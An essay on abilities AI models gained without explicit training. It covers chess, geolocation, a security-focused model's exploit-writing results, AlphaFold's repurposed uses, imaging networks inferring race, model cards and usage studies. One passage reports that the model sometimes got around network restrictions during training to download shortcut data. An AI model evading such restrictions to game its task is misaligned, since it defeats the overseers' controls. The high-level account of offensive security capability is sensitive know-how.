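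The demonstrations were easy for other users to repeat, but they made GPT-3 look more capable than it was. In 2021 OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public code. The paper introduced a test of 164 short programming problems, scored by running the code and checking its results. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. But GPT-3's score of zero hid the beginnings of a skill that fine-tuning soon made useful.

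In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues a text instead of chatting. Within days, users found that it played chess well if they gave it the record of a game in standard notation and let it write the next move. They estimated its Elo rating at about 1,800, the level of a strong club player. Others had it play many games against chess programs and got similar estimates, though it sometimes made illegal moves. OpenAI's chat models of the time played much worse, as did many later models that were better at almost everything else.

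Three months later, in a paper about supervising strong models with weaker ones, OpenAI's researchers mentioned that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in that notation, and only games with players rated 1,800 or higher. The games used to train the model that users had tested were probably selected in a similar way, but the disclosure doesn't prove this because it concerned only GPT-4. A model can learn a fair amount of chess from game records alone. In early 2024 the programmer Adam Karvonen reported that a network of only 50 million parameters, trained solely on chess games, had reached a rating of about 1,300.

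A more recent example is working out where a photograph was taken. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that can crop and enlarge images while it works, and users soon found that it could often identify the location from plants, road markings and buildings. This startled many of them, but it can't have surprised OpenAI much. In 2023, when the company added image input to GPT-4, it reported having tested whether the model could name the city in a photograph. Testing a model's own ability to do this requires removing the location data that phones store in image files and switching off web search.

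"Nobody trained it" describes GPT-3's ability to write code fairly well, since no one appears to have planned it, but it is a poor description of the chess ability. The developer had tested for the ability with photographs long before most users noticed it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is in computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to a limited group of partners because the model could be used to attack other people's software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them. They wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" it to have these abilities, which they attributed to general improvements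 in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, uses flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, which version 148 fixed. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

According to the system card, the document Anthropic published on the model's tests and risks, the standard form of this experiment has 250 trials, with five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. If the 181 successes come from one full set of trials, the success rate was 72%. Chance can't explain a gap that wide between the models. However, the tests ran on a copy of Firefox's script engine without the protective layers that normally contain an attack, so success there falls short of taking over an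 ordinary user's computer. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two flaws, so Mythos Preview was very reliable at exploiting those two but didn't exploit 181 different ones. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only unreliably.

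Anthropic's own staff found the ability early. The company made a first version available internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Some reports from that period are anecdotal. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how often such requests failed. They are more careful about cost. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

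Outsiders could not check most of these findings at the time, because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published fingerprints of some of their documents, which are short codes computed from the files that don't reveal their contents. When Anthropic later releases a file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had that same file in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the file contains a working exploit. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model.

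### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

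That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Opus 4.6 finished in none of its ten attempts, but if the two models were equally good, all three successes would still have gone to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which is a more informative comparison. The network also had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

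Other researchers have built tests specifically for exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, which contains 898 known flaws in real software. With a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15, counting only exploits that used the intended flaw. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's script engine, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21. No other model tested did so on the benchmark's standard scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself in both cases, although the ExploitBench team checked its results and transcripts, so outside researchers designed the tests but largely did not reproduce the results.

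Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Part of the disagreement arose because several comparisons had used an early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger one in April. The stronger version completed a simulated industrial control network in 3 of 10 attempts, which Mythos Preview had failed to do in the institute's first published tests.

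Mythos Preview improved on earlier models much more clearly at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, according to a security startup that Epoch AI cites. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. So earlier models could probably find flaws but mostly could not write exploits, even if Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws mattered.

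### Whether anyone trained the security skills

None of these tests shows where the skill came from. Epoch AI measured the size of the jump, which would look the same on the index whatever its cause.

Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview directly on security through reinforcement learning. They had no inside information, but their reasoning is plausible. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check success automatically, and it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. There is an enormous amount of free software to practice on. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models to write code, and it had years of security tests that it could have turned into exercises. The pattern of gains fits too, since an unusually large gain in one skill often means that developers have worked on it. Making a model larger usually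 improves it moderately at many things, whereas Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, a good deal at software engineering, and less elsewhere.

Another suggestion is that Anthropic trained this ability unintentionally. The company reported that in about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. Nobody outside the company knows how many episodes there were, but if there were 100 million, this would have happened 10,000 times, and the training process may have rewarded many of those attempts. The model would then have had some practice breaking rules in computer systems without anyone setting that as a task. But such practice may make a model more inclined to break out without making it much more skillful, and training environments are a narrow set of targets compared with browsers and operating systems.

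Anthropic's phrase "did not explicitly train" could mean that training contained no security tasks, that the coding tasks included some security work but nobody aimed for exploits, or that nobody intended the practice the model got. The training text certainly included knowledge of security. Carlini and colleagues say that the model's methods are well known in the field even where the particular flaws and combinations are new, and in a few tests on known Linux flaws the model referred to published walkthroughs. An unknown flaw can't have been in the training data, so the model can't have memorized the answer, but it may have practiced on similar problems.

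The company's later models provide something close to an experiment. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says it "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results on the same Firefox test, which can be set beside those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Model | Working exploits in 250 trials | Success rate | Odds of success |
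|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% | 0.10 to 1 |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 7.6 to 1 |

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about elevenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, though neither model had deliberate security training. This is good evidence for Anthropic's general claim that such skills can grow as a by-product of other improvements. The odds rose a further sevenfold or so from Opus 5 to Mythos 5. General ability doesn't obviously explain this second rise, because Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of coding and office work.

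Something else must account for the rest, possibly deliberate training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that model size also matters, since larger models may gain more on the most complex tasks than on everyday ones. In the institute's simulated networks, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and completed the 32-step attack in 8 of 10 attempts. If security skill came only from security training, Opus 5 should have lagged behind them there too.

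The experiment has some weaknesses. Opus 5's training text runs to May 2026, by which time Anthropic had published articles about the Firefox experiment and Firefox 148 had fixed the flaws. Opus 5 may have read about the flaws in the test, and if it relied on the same two as Mythos Preview, even a little reading would have helped it a lot. Its training data also included text generated by other models. If one of those models was good at security, Opus 5 could have picked up some of that skill even though nobody gave it a security task.

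Anthropic's wording also changed. It said it had not explicitly trained the abilities in Mythos Preview, but for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 it made the stronger statement that it had avoided training on the tasks. Different people may have drafted the documents, but a company that decides to avoid a kind of training may have been doing some of it before. Anthropic says it experimented with reducing security skills more than other skills while training Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. If this works at all, a developer can partly separate the ability to attack software from the ability to write it, so the two did not have to improve together in Mythos Preview.

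General improvement probably explains much of the jump, and some practice at security, deliberate or not, may well explain the rest. I would not rely on an exact split, and an outsider has no way to measure it.

### How often it happens

Case reports show that some models on the market or close to release have abilities that no specification lists. GPT-3 was writing code for the public weeks after outsiders got access, and in 2026 an unreleased model surprised its company's own engineers. These reports don't show how common such abilities are. As with earlier technologies, the number found also depends on how many people are looking, and nobody has counted the requests that failed.

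A developer could settle whether it trained a model for an ability by letting an outside reviewer search its training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. It could also train two copies of the model, one of them without any security-related tasks, though this would be extremely expensive for a model the size of Mythos Preview.

Where a model's skills come from matters to an operator who wants to know what the next model will do. If new abilities come mainly from deliberate training, the developer has a list of the tasks it trained on and could warn the refund shop that the next version has practiced writing official-looking documents. If they come mainly from general improvement, the developer has no such list and may learn about the fake receipts at the same time as the shop.

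## Unplanned abilities in specialist models such as AlphaFold

GPT-3 and Mythos Preview learned from an enormous range of writing, so it isn't very surprising that they had abilities nobody had listed. Drexler claimed that systems built for one task would reliably lack abilities far from that task, and AlphaFold 2 is a fairer test of this claim. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it for a single scientific task and published the code and weights in July 2021. Biologists have been trying to use it for other tasks ever since.

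### One sequence in, one shape out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

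The network also takes in an alignment, a table of similar sequences from related proteins with matching positions in the same column. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often goes with a change at the other, which biologists call coevolution. The alignment therefore gives clues to which parts lie close together. When the shapes of a few related proteins are known, the network receives those too. It returns the position of every atom except hydrogen, and a score from 0 to 100 estimating the accuracy of each position.

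Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on protein shapes that laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank by 30 April 2018. They then used it to predict shapes for about 356,000 more sequences, and trained the final version on both those predictions and the measured shapes. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

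### A loose string between two proteins

Many proteins work only when attached to others. Jumper and colleagues had trained AlphaFold on single chains, and they expected that "a future system" would predict complexes of different chains. Within days of the release, Yoshitaka Moriwaki of the University of Tokyo reported on Twitter that the published weights could already predict some complexes of two proteins. He joined the two sequences with a long linker and submitted them as one protein. Minkyung Baek of the University of Washington got a similar result without a linker by leaving a large gap in the position numbering between the two sequences. DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on complexes, that October.

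This was a new capability and not just a new use, because nobody could have used the accuracy on single chains to calculate how well it would work. The same is true of amantadine's effect on Parkinson's disease, which was also a new capability.

Tsaban, Varga and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing protein folding neural networks for peptide–protein docking*, tested the trick on peptides, very short chains that often bind to larger proteins. They joined the peptide to the end of the larger protein's sequence with a run of glycine, the smallest amino acid. When the method works, AlphaFold treats the glycines as a loose loop and places the peptide in its binding site. When it fails, the loop often sticks out into space with the peptide at the end, so the failure is easy to see.

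They made five predictions this way and five with the chains entered separately, then counted only the best of the ten. For 12 peptides with a known binding pattern, 75% of the results were within 1.5 ångströms of the measured position. For a broader set of 96, almost half were within 2.5 ångströms. These figures overstate how accurate the method would be for a new peptide, because the researchers picked the best prediction by comparing it with the measured position, which a user wouldn't have. The confidence score partly makes up for this. About 75% of the positions that scored above 70 were accurate, and that cutoff missed only 8% of the accurate ones.

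The same trick failed in RoseTTAFold, a rival network, which tended to fold the glycines into a compact shape. Tsaban and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, from which AlphaFold's developers had not removed the parts of proteins that lack a fixed structure. The trick worked less well in ESMFold, a third network. *Protein–Peptide Docking with ESMFold Language Model* reports that ESMFold gave 23 acceptable results on 112 test cases, while two versions of AlphaFold-Multimer gave 66 and 75. A buyer who compared how well AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold predict single chains would have had no reason to expect that only one could dock peptides.

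### The confidence score as a detector

Some stretches of protein, which biologists call disordered, never settle into one shape. AlphaFold's confidence score was meant to show users which parts of a prediction to trust. But a low score can also mean that there is no fixed shape to predict, so the score is also useful for detecting disorder.

DeepMind researchers ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), published a week after the main AlphaFold paper. Laboratory structures covered 17% of the positions in those proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. The researchers identified some of the remaining regions as probably disordered.

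However, a high confidence score can be misleading. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) cites work in which AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted regular folds for some repetitive sequences that are disordered.

### Running the network in reverse

AlphaFold's confidence score can also rank shapes produced by other methods. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov put candidate shapes for a protein into the input that normally holds the shapes of its relatives, left out the alignment, and ranked the candidates by the score. The ranking picked out good models of 283 proteins. *Enhanced antibody-antigen structure prediction from molecular docking using AlphaFold2* describes a similar method for antibodies and their targets. The researchers joined the chains with 50-unit linkers, removed side-chain detail from the candidate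 shape, and emptied the alignment.

Designing a protein is a larger step. A designer starts with a goal, such as a protein that sticks to a particular receptor, and needs a sequence that achieves it. During training, a program changes AlphaFold's weights $\theta$ to reduce its error on known sequences. A designer can instead keep the weights fixed and change the sequence $s$:

$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\, \frac{\partial L(f_\theta(s))}{\partial s}$$

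Here $f_\theta(s)$ is AlphaFold's prediction for the sequence, $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the goal, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each position must end up as a single amino acid, so the program first treats it as a blend of all 20 and gradually forces it towards one. After many rounds, it has a sequence that AlphaFold predicts will meet the goal.

That prediction can be wrong. Many early sequences made this way scored well but dissolved poorly when laboratories produced them, so designers added a second network to rewrite parts of the sequence. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, combines these steps to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. It optimizes the sequence through AlphaFold-Multimer, uses a second network to rewrite the parts away from the contact surface, and checks the result with the single-chain version of AlphaFold.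 In laboratory tests, 10% to 100% of the designs bound, depending on the target. Earlier methods often required laboratories to screen thousands of candidates.

The success rate is for the whole pipeline, so it is only partly due to AlphaFold. Computing the derivative in the formula requires the model's weights, so someone who can only submit sequences to a website can't do it. They could still change one amino acid at a time and keep the changes that help, but this would take far more predictions.

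### Several shapes from one sequence

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold normally predicts only one shape. Researchers found that they could sometimes get others by changing the alignment of related protein sequences that AlphaFold takes as input. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review, describes groups that gave the network a different random part of the alignment on each run. In *SPEACH_AF*, Stein and Mchaourab (2022) instead changed selected positions throughout the alignment.

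Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, sorted the alignment into groups of similar sequences and ran AlphaFold on each group, a method they called AF-Cluster. Their main example was KaiB, a protein in the daily clock of some bacteria that refolds about 40 of its 108 amino acids into a different structure. AF-Cluster predicted both of KaiB's folds. With the full alignment, AlphaFold predicted the less stable fold. With only the 50 closest relatives it predicted the more stable one, and with the closest 100 it predicted the less stable one again.

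They then tested two predictions in the laboratory with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which can reveal the shape of a protein in solution. AF-Cluster had predicted that a little-studied relative of KaiB would favor the rarer fold, and NMR confirmed this. The researchers also used AF-Cluster to choose three mutations that should push another KaiB protein into the rarer fold. The mutations raised the share of molecules in that fold from 11% to 86%.

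According to the same review, early studies suggested that AlphaFold 2 could not predict how a mutation changes a protein's shape. This is probably because changing one letter in the sequence has little effect when the rest of the alignment stays the same. *Predicting Relative Populations of Protein Conformations without a Physics Engine Using AlphaFold2* (2023) reports that smaller alignments helped. The method predicted whether mutations would make the active shape of certain enzymes more or less common with up to 80% accuracy, but not the size of the change. Wayment-Steele and colleagues tested AF-Cluster on 12 sets of mutations in another protein system. It predicted the right fold for 10 of them, against 8 for ordinary AlphaFold, a difference that could easily be chance.

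DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaFold to predict which human mutations cause disease, using data about which variants are common in people and other primates. It released the resulting model in 2023 as AlphaMissense.

### Physics or memory

Roney and Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold had learned an approximate version of the physics of folding, in which a protein settles into a shape with low energy. On this view, the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right region of possible shapes, then uses the learned physics to find a low-energy shape there. If they are right, AlphaFold could find a fold that nobody has seen, given a suitable alignment. But if it has memorized shapes from the Protein Data Bank, its successes with proteins like KaiB are little evidence of how well it would predict new ones, because both of KaiB's folds were already in the data bank.

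Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) argued in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* that AlphaFold predicts a protein's alternative folds largely from memory. They used several versions of AlphaFold and several methods to generate more than 280,000 predictions for 92 proteins that switch between two known folds, nearly all of them probably in the training data. For 32 of the proteins (35%), the predictions included matches to both folds. They then tried seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data and succeeded with one.

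The comparison between 35% and one in seven is weaker than it looks. If the true success rate were 35% for both groups, a test of seven proteins would give one success or none about a quarter of the time. Five of the seven were also relatives of the protein RfaH, so they were not independent tests.

A more direct test used RfaH itself. One end of this protein folds into helices when attached to the rest, but into flat sheets when alone. The researchers gave AlphaFold only that end, with no alignment and a single pass through the network, and all 25 predictions were helices. A prediction based on physics should have been sheets, while the data bank contains the whole protein with helices at that end. The researchers also ranked the two folds of each protein by Roney and Ovchinnikov's method, which picked the more stable fold half the time, no better than chance.

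The confidence score worked well for peptides but was misleading here. About 30% of AF-Cluster's predictions matched neither known fold, but the share was nearly 70% among its top-ranked predictions, so keeping only the most confident results would have increased the share of wrong ones.

The two sides also disagree about AF-Cluster itself. Wayment-Steele and colleagues found that random parts of the alignment almost never gave KaiB's more stable fold. Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, concluded from the results in the Wayment-Steele paper that random sampling did better than clustering. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster*, by the same critics, got predictions close to AF-Cluster's for relatives of KaiB without an alignment. But Wayment-Steele and colleagues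 reported that the prediction for the relative they had measured was wrong without an alignment. Different settings may explain the conflict.

Wayment-Steele's group answered the critics by shuffling the columns of its alignments, which should destroy the signal from coevolution, and AlphaFold then predicted the right folds less often. Lee and Porter reply that this doesn't show whether AlphaFold could have predicted the folds without having them in its training data. They tested CFold, which Bryant and Noé built for *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations* by retraining AlphaFold's design on data that left out the alternative shapes. CFold made 1,200 predictions from the 12 groups of sequences that Wayment-Steele's group had highlighted, and none matched the measured shapes. This is strong evidence that the training data matters, but CFold is a separate network trained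 on less data, which may also have made it worse at using small alignments.

Lee and Porter's January 2026 review presents one side of the dispute, since Porter also co-wrote the critiques, but they concede a good deal to the other side. CFold found the usual folds of RfaH and another disputed protein from full alignments, and it predicted 57% of the alternative shapes in its own test, mostly when the change was small or moderate. So this kind of network can predict some shapes that were not in its training data. No AlphaFold-based method yet reliably predicts a large refolding that was missing from the data.

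Researchers still disagree about how AlphaFold predicts alternative protein shapes. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2*, continue to look for signals of each shape in the sequence alignment. Lee, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association*, built a method that relies on what AlphaFold learned about structures in training, and report that it outperforms the other methods. Someone selling a service that predicts alternative shapes could use either method, but would have to say whether the accuracy figures came from proteins in the network's training data.

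### Sex in the retina and race in the X-ray

Drexler's other reason for expecting abilities to be absent was that information missing from a system's inputs will be missing from its outputs. Two cases from medical imaging show that people can badly misjudge what the inputs contain.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from about 284,000 patients. It could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it rated the man more likely to be male 97% of the time. It also estimated age with an average error of about three years. Eye doctors had examined such images for generations without knowing that they could reveal a patient's sex.

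In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues did the same for self-reported race, using X-rays and other scans. On X-rays, their networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, though radiologists can't tell a patient's race from these images. Body size and differences in disease explained little of the result. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that people could not tell they were X-rays. Nobody has fully explained what in the images the networks were using.

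The researchers trained the networks to predict sex and race, so neither ability appeared by accident in a system made for something else. It was surprising that the images contained this information. A network trained to find pneumonia may or may not use it. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect disease do use such characteristics as shortcuts, and that networks that encode less about them are often fairer at new hospitals.

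Suppose a company sells a service that looks for pneumonia, and its specification lists a chest X-ray as the only input. Even though the company removed race from the patient records, the service could treat patients differently by race without the company realizing it, because the X-ray itself shows a patient's probable race. If doctors missed pneumonia more often in one group, a network trained on their diagnoses could learn to miss it in that group too.

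An average can hide this. If the service finds 93% of cases among 9,000 patients in one group and 75% among 1,000 in another, it finds 91.2% overall. The company could truthfully specify 91%, even though the service would be more than three times as likely to miss a case in the smaller group. To report accuracy for each group, the company would need to know the race of the patients in its test set, including any whose records it had stripped of that information.

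### Near and far from the training task

AlphaFold's uses have gone "far beyond its initial target" of single proteins in one shape, according to the review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. But they all concern proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Nobody has found AlphaFold translating text, so Drexler's claim holds for tasks that distant. This is an easy test because AlphaFold takes amino acid sequences and outputs coordinates, so there is no sensible way to give it a French sentence. The confidence here comes from Drexler's argument about information, since the training data contained no French, rather than from a failed search for the ability.

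The range of near tasks is harder to describe, because even within protein science, what AlphaFold learned helps with some questions and not others. *When Does Structure Help* (2026) compares feeding the numbers inside AlphaFold into a simple predictor for a new task with using a language model trained only on protein sequences. AlphaFold's numbers added nothing for predicting where proteins bind, but they were uniquely useful for allostery, in which a molecule attaches at one place and affects a distant part of the protein. Someone who knew only that both tasks concern proteins could not have predicted which one would benefit.

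Two tasks can also require similar knowledge but have very different consequences. Predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein to block a receptor draw on much of the same learning, but a regulator might well treat the second as a different product. DeepMind accurately described AlphaFold as a structure predictor, but that description did not indicate that other people would use the weights for design.

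A builder who trains a model on narrow data can therefore rule out abilities far from that data with some confidence, but still has to test for abilities close to it. For the general model behind the refund assistant, most of the abilities that worry the operator are close to its training data.

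## Documented uses and observed uses of deployed models

Developers who sell access to a general model, or release one for download, usually publish a document describing what it is for. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published studies of what their customers ask for. The refund assistant's operator could consult both, but neither is a list of the model's abilities, because the documents cover the uses developers had in mind and the studies cover what people have tried.

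### What developers write in a model card

Developers usually document a model's uses in a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a page or two with every trained model, covering its tests, data and intended use. The intended-use section has fields for main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. The paper modeled the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys and on the datasheets that come with electronic parts. One of its examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

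"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one for a network that detects smiles and one for a network that detects toxic comments. Each card has a field for out-of-scope uses. The developer of a smile detector can think of the few tasks that people might confuse with smile detection. For a general model, that field could include almost any task that involves text.

OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, in January 2021. A user who types "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" has made a classifier for cats and dogs without training anything, so users decide which tasks CLIP performs. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP put "any deployed use case", commercial or not, out of scope. It advised against even restricted image search unless someone had thoroughly tested the model with a fixed set of categories, because CLIP's performance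 varied so much with the categories chosen.

The card appears on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on a page that shows 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in a month. The number of users may be much smaller, since one automated program may download the same file hundreds of times, and some downloads may have been for research, which was within scope. Still, at least one downloader was very likely running a product.

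The developers of Falcon-180B, a general language model from 2023, excluded much less. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes an entry from the model's out-of-scope section, "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". Few companies would call their assessment inadequate, so this entry excludes almost no one.

An out-of-scope entry in a model card may mean that the model does something badly, that nobody has tested it, or that the developer disapproves of the use. OpenAI limited CLIP to English because it had not deliberately trained or tested the model in other languages. It excluded surveillance and facial recognition regardless of how well the model performed, so their exclusion doesn't show that CLIP can't classify faces. The same card reported that CLIP could classify photographs of faces by gender with over 96% accuracy and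 by race with about 93%.

The out-of-scope field of the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) covers potential misuse as well as uses the model was not designed for. A developer has little reason to warn against a misuse that the model could not carry out, so a misuse listed there is weak evidence that the model has the ability, or at least that its developer suspects it does.

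### How many developers fill in the fields

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. The study used keywords to identify each card's sections, then grouped similar sentences to see what developers wrote in them.

| What the card contained | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
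|---|---|---|
| A section on training | 74.3% | 81% |
| A section on limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| A section on evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Misapplications, as a share of filled-in Uses sections | 8.1% | 44.6% |
| Disclaimers, as a share of filled-in Limitations sections | 11.6% | 89.2% |

Even if all 32,111 model cards had a Uses section, no more than about 2,600 would have mentioned a misapplication. Developers of popular models did better, but most still left out limitations. The share of cards with a limitations section also fell over time.

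These figures are four years old, and most of the models were small and specialized. A more recent survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), checked 100 Hugging Face cards of many kinds and found that roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. That doesn't show that developers have improved since 2022, because the sample was small and the researchers scored the cards differently.

The best survey of the largest companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney both scored 14.

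The fall is probably due in part to the researchers rewriting many of the questions and adding companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models and what effects that use had. One of the index's new questions is which abilities a company deliberately optimized after pretraining. A full answer from Anthropic would have largely settled where Mythos Preview got its security skills. The index awards points for disclosure without checking whether a statement is complete, so a company can score well on permitted uses with a list that leaves out what most of its customers do.

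### How companies count what people ask for

Logs can fill some of that gap, though only the company that runs a service has them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study of ChatGPT's consumer accounts from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI, whose economists did much of the work, says the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations.

A program draws a random sample of messages and removes personal details. A language model then classifies each message, using up to ten earlier ones as context, by choosing from a list of answers to a question such as "Which of these topics does the message belong to?" The researchers count the answers without reading the conversations. To check the method, they compared the model's labels with human labels on a public collection of chats.

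Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Computer programming and self-expression were both small.

Anthropic uses a similar method for its Economic Index. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) explains that it asks its own model, Claude, a fixed set of questions about anonymized transcripts. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product and a million from its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, all from one week in February. In the chat product, 35% of conversations involved tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, 42% were personal and 12% were coursework.

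In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a label for what each conversation produced. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

Programming made up a small share of ChatGPT's traffic and a large share of Claude's, although both products' models could write code. Some of the difference arises because the two companies used different categories, but they also have different customers. A low share for a particular use is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do it.

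### What the counts leave out

Rare uses are the hardest to measure. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 includes a request for a forged document, and the labeling model flags 90% of these but also 1% of the others. In a sample of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990. The published share would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure, and 92% of the flagged conversations would contain no such request. A use that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not be in the sample at all.

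The categories also limit what a study can find. Anthropic's list of tasks comes from an American government catalogue of what workers do in each job. If customers invented a use that belongs to no job, the labeling model would have to file it under an existing task. So when Anthropic reports in the March edition that almost all of the tasks in its sample had appeared in earlier ones, this may not mean that people are running out of new things to ask. Anthropic also groups similar requests without a fixed list, which could reveal such a use if enough people made the request, but companies usually drop or merge very small groups to protect privacy.

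Other uses never reach the logs that the companies study. Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic that goes directly through the company, so they leave out a shop that buys the same model through another company's cloud service. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts and left out businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Nobody can count requests to models with downloadable weights, such as CLIP and Falcon-180B, that people run on their own machines. If the refund assistant's traffic did go directly to Anthropic, the study would probably label it as customer support for payments, which is common in the API data, and a request with a fake receipt could get the same label.

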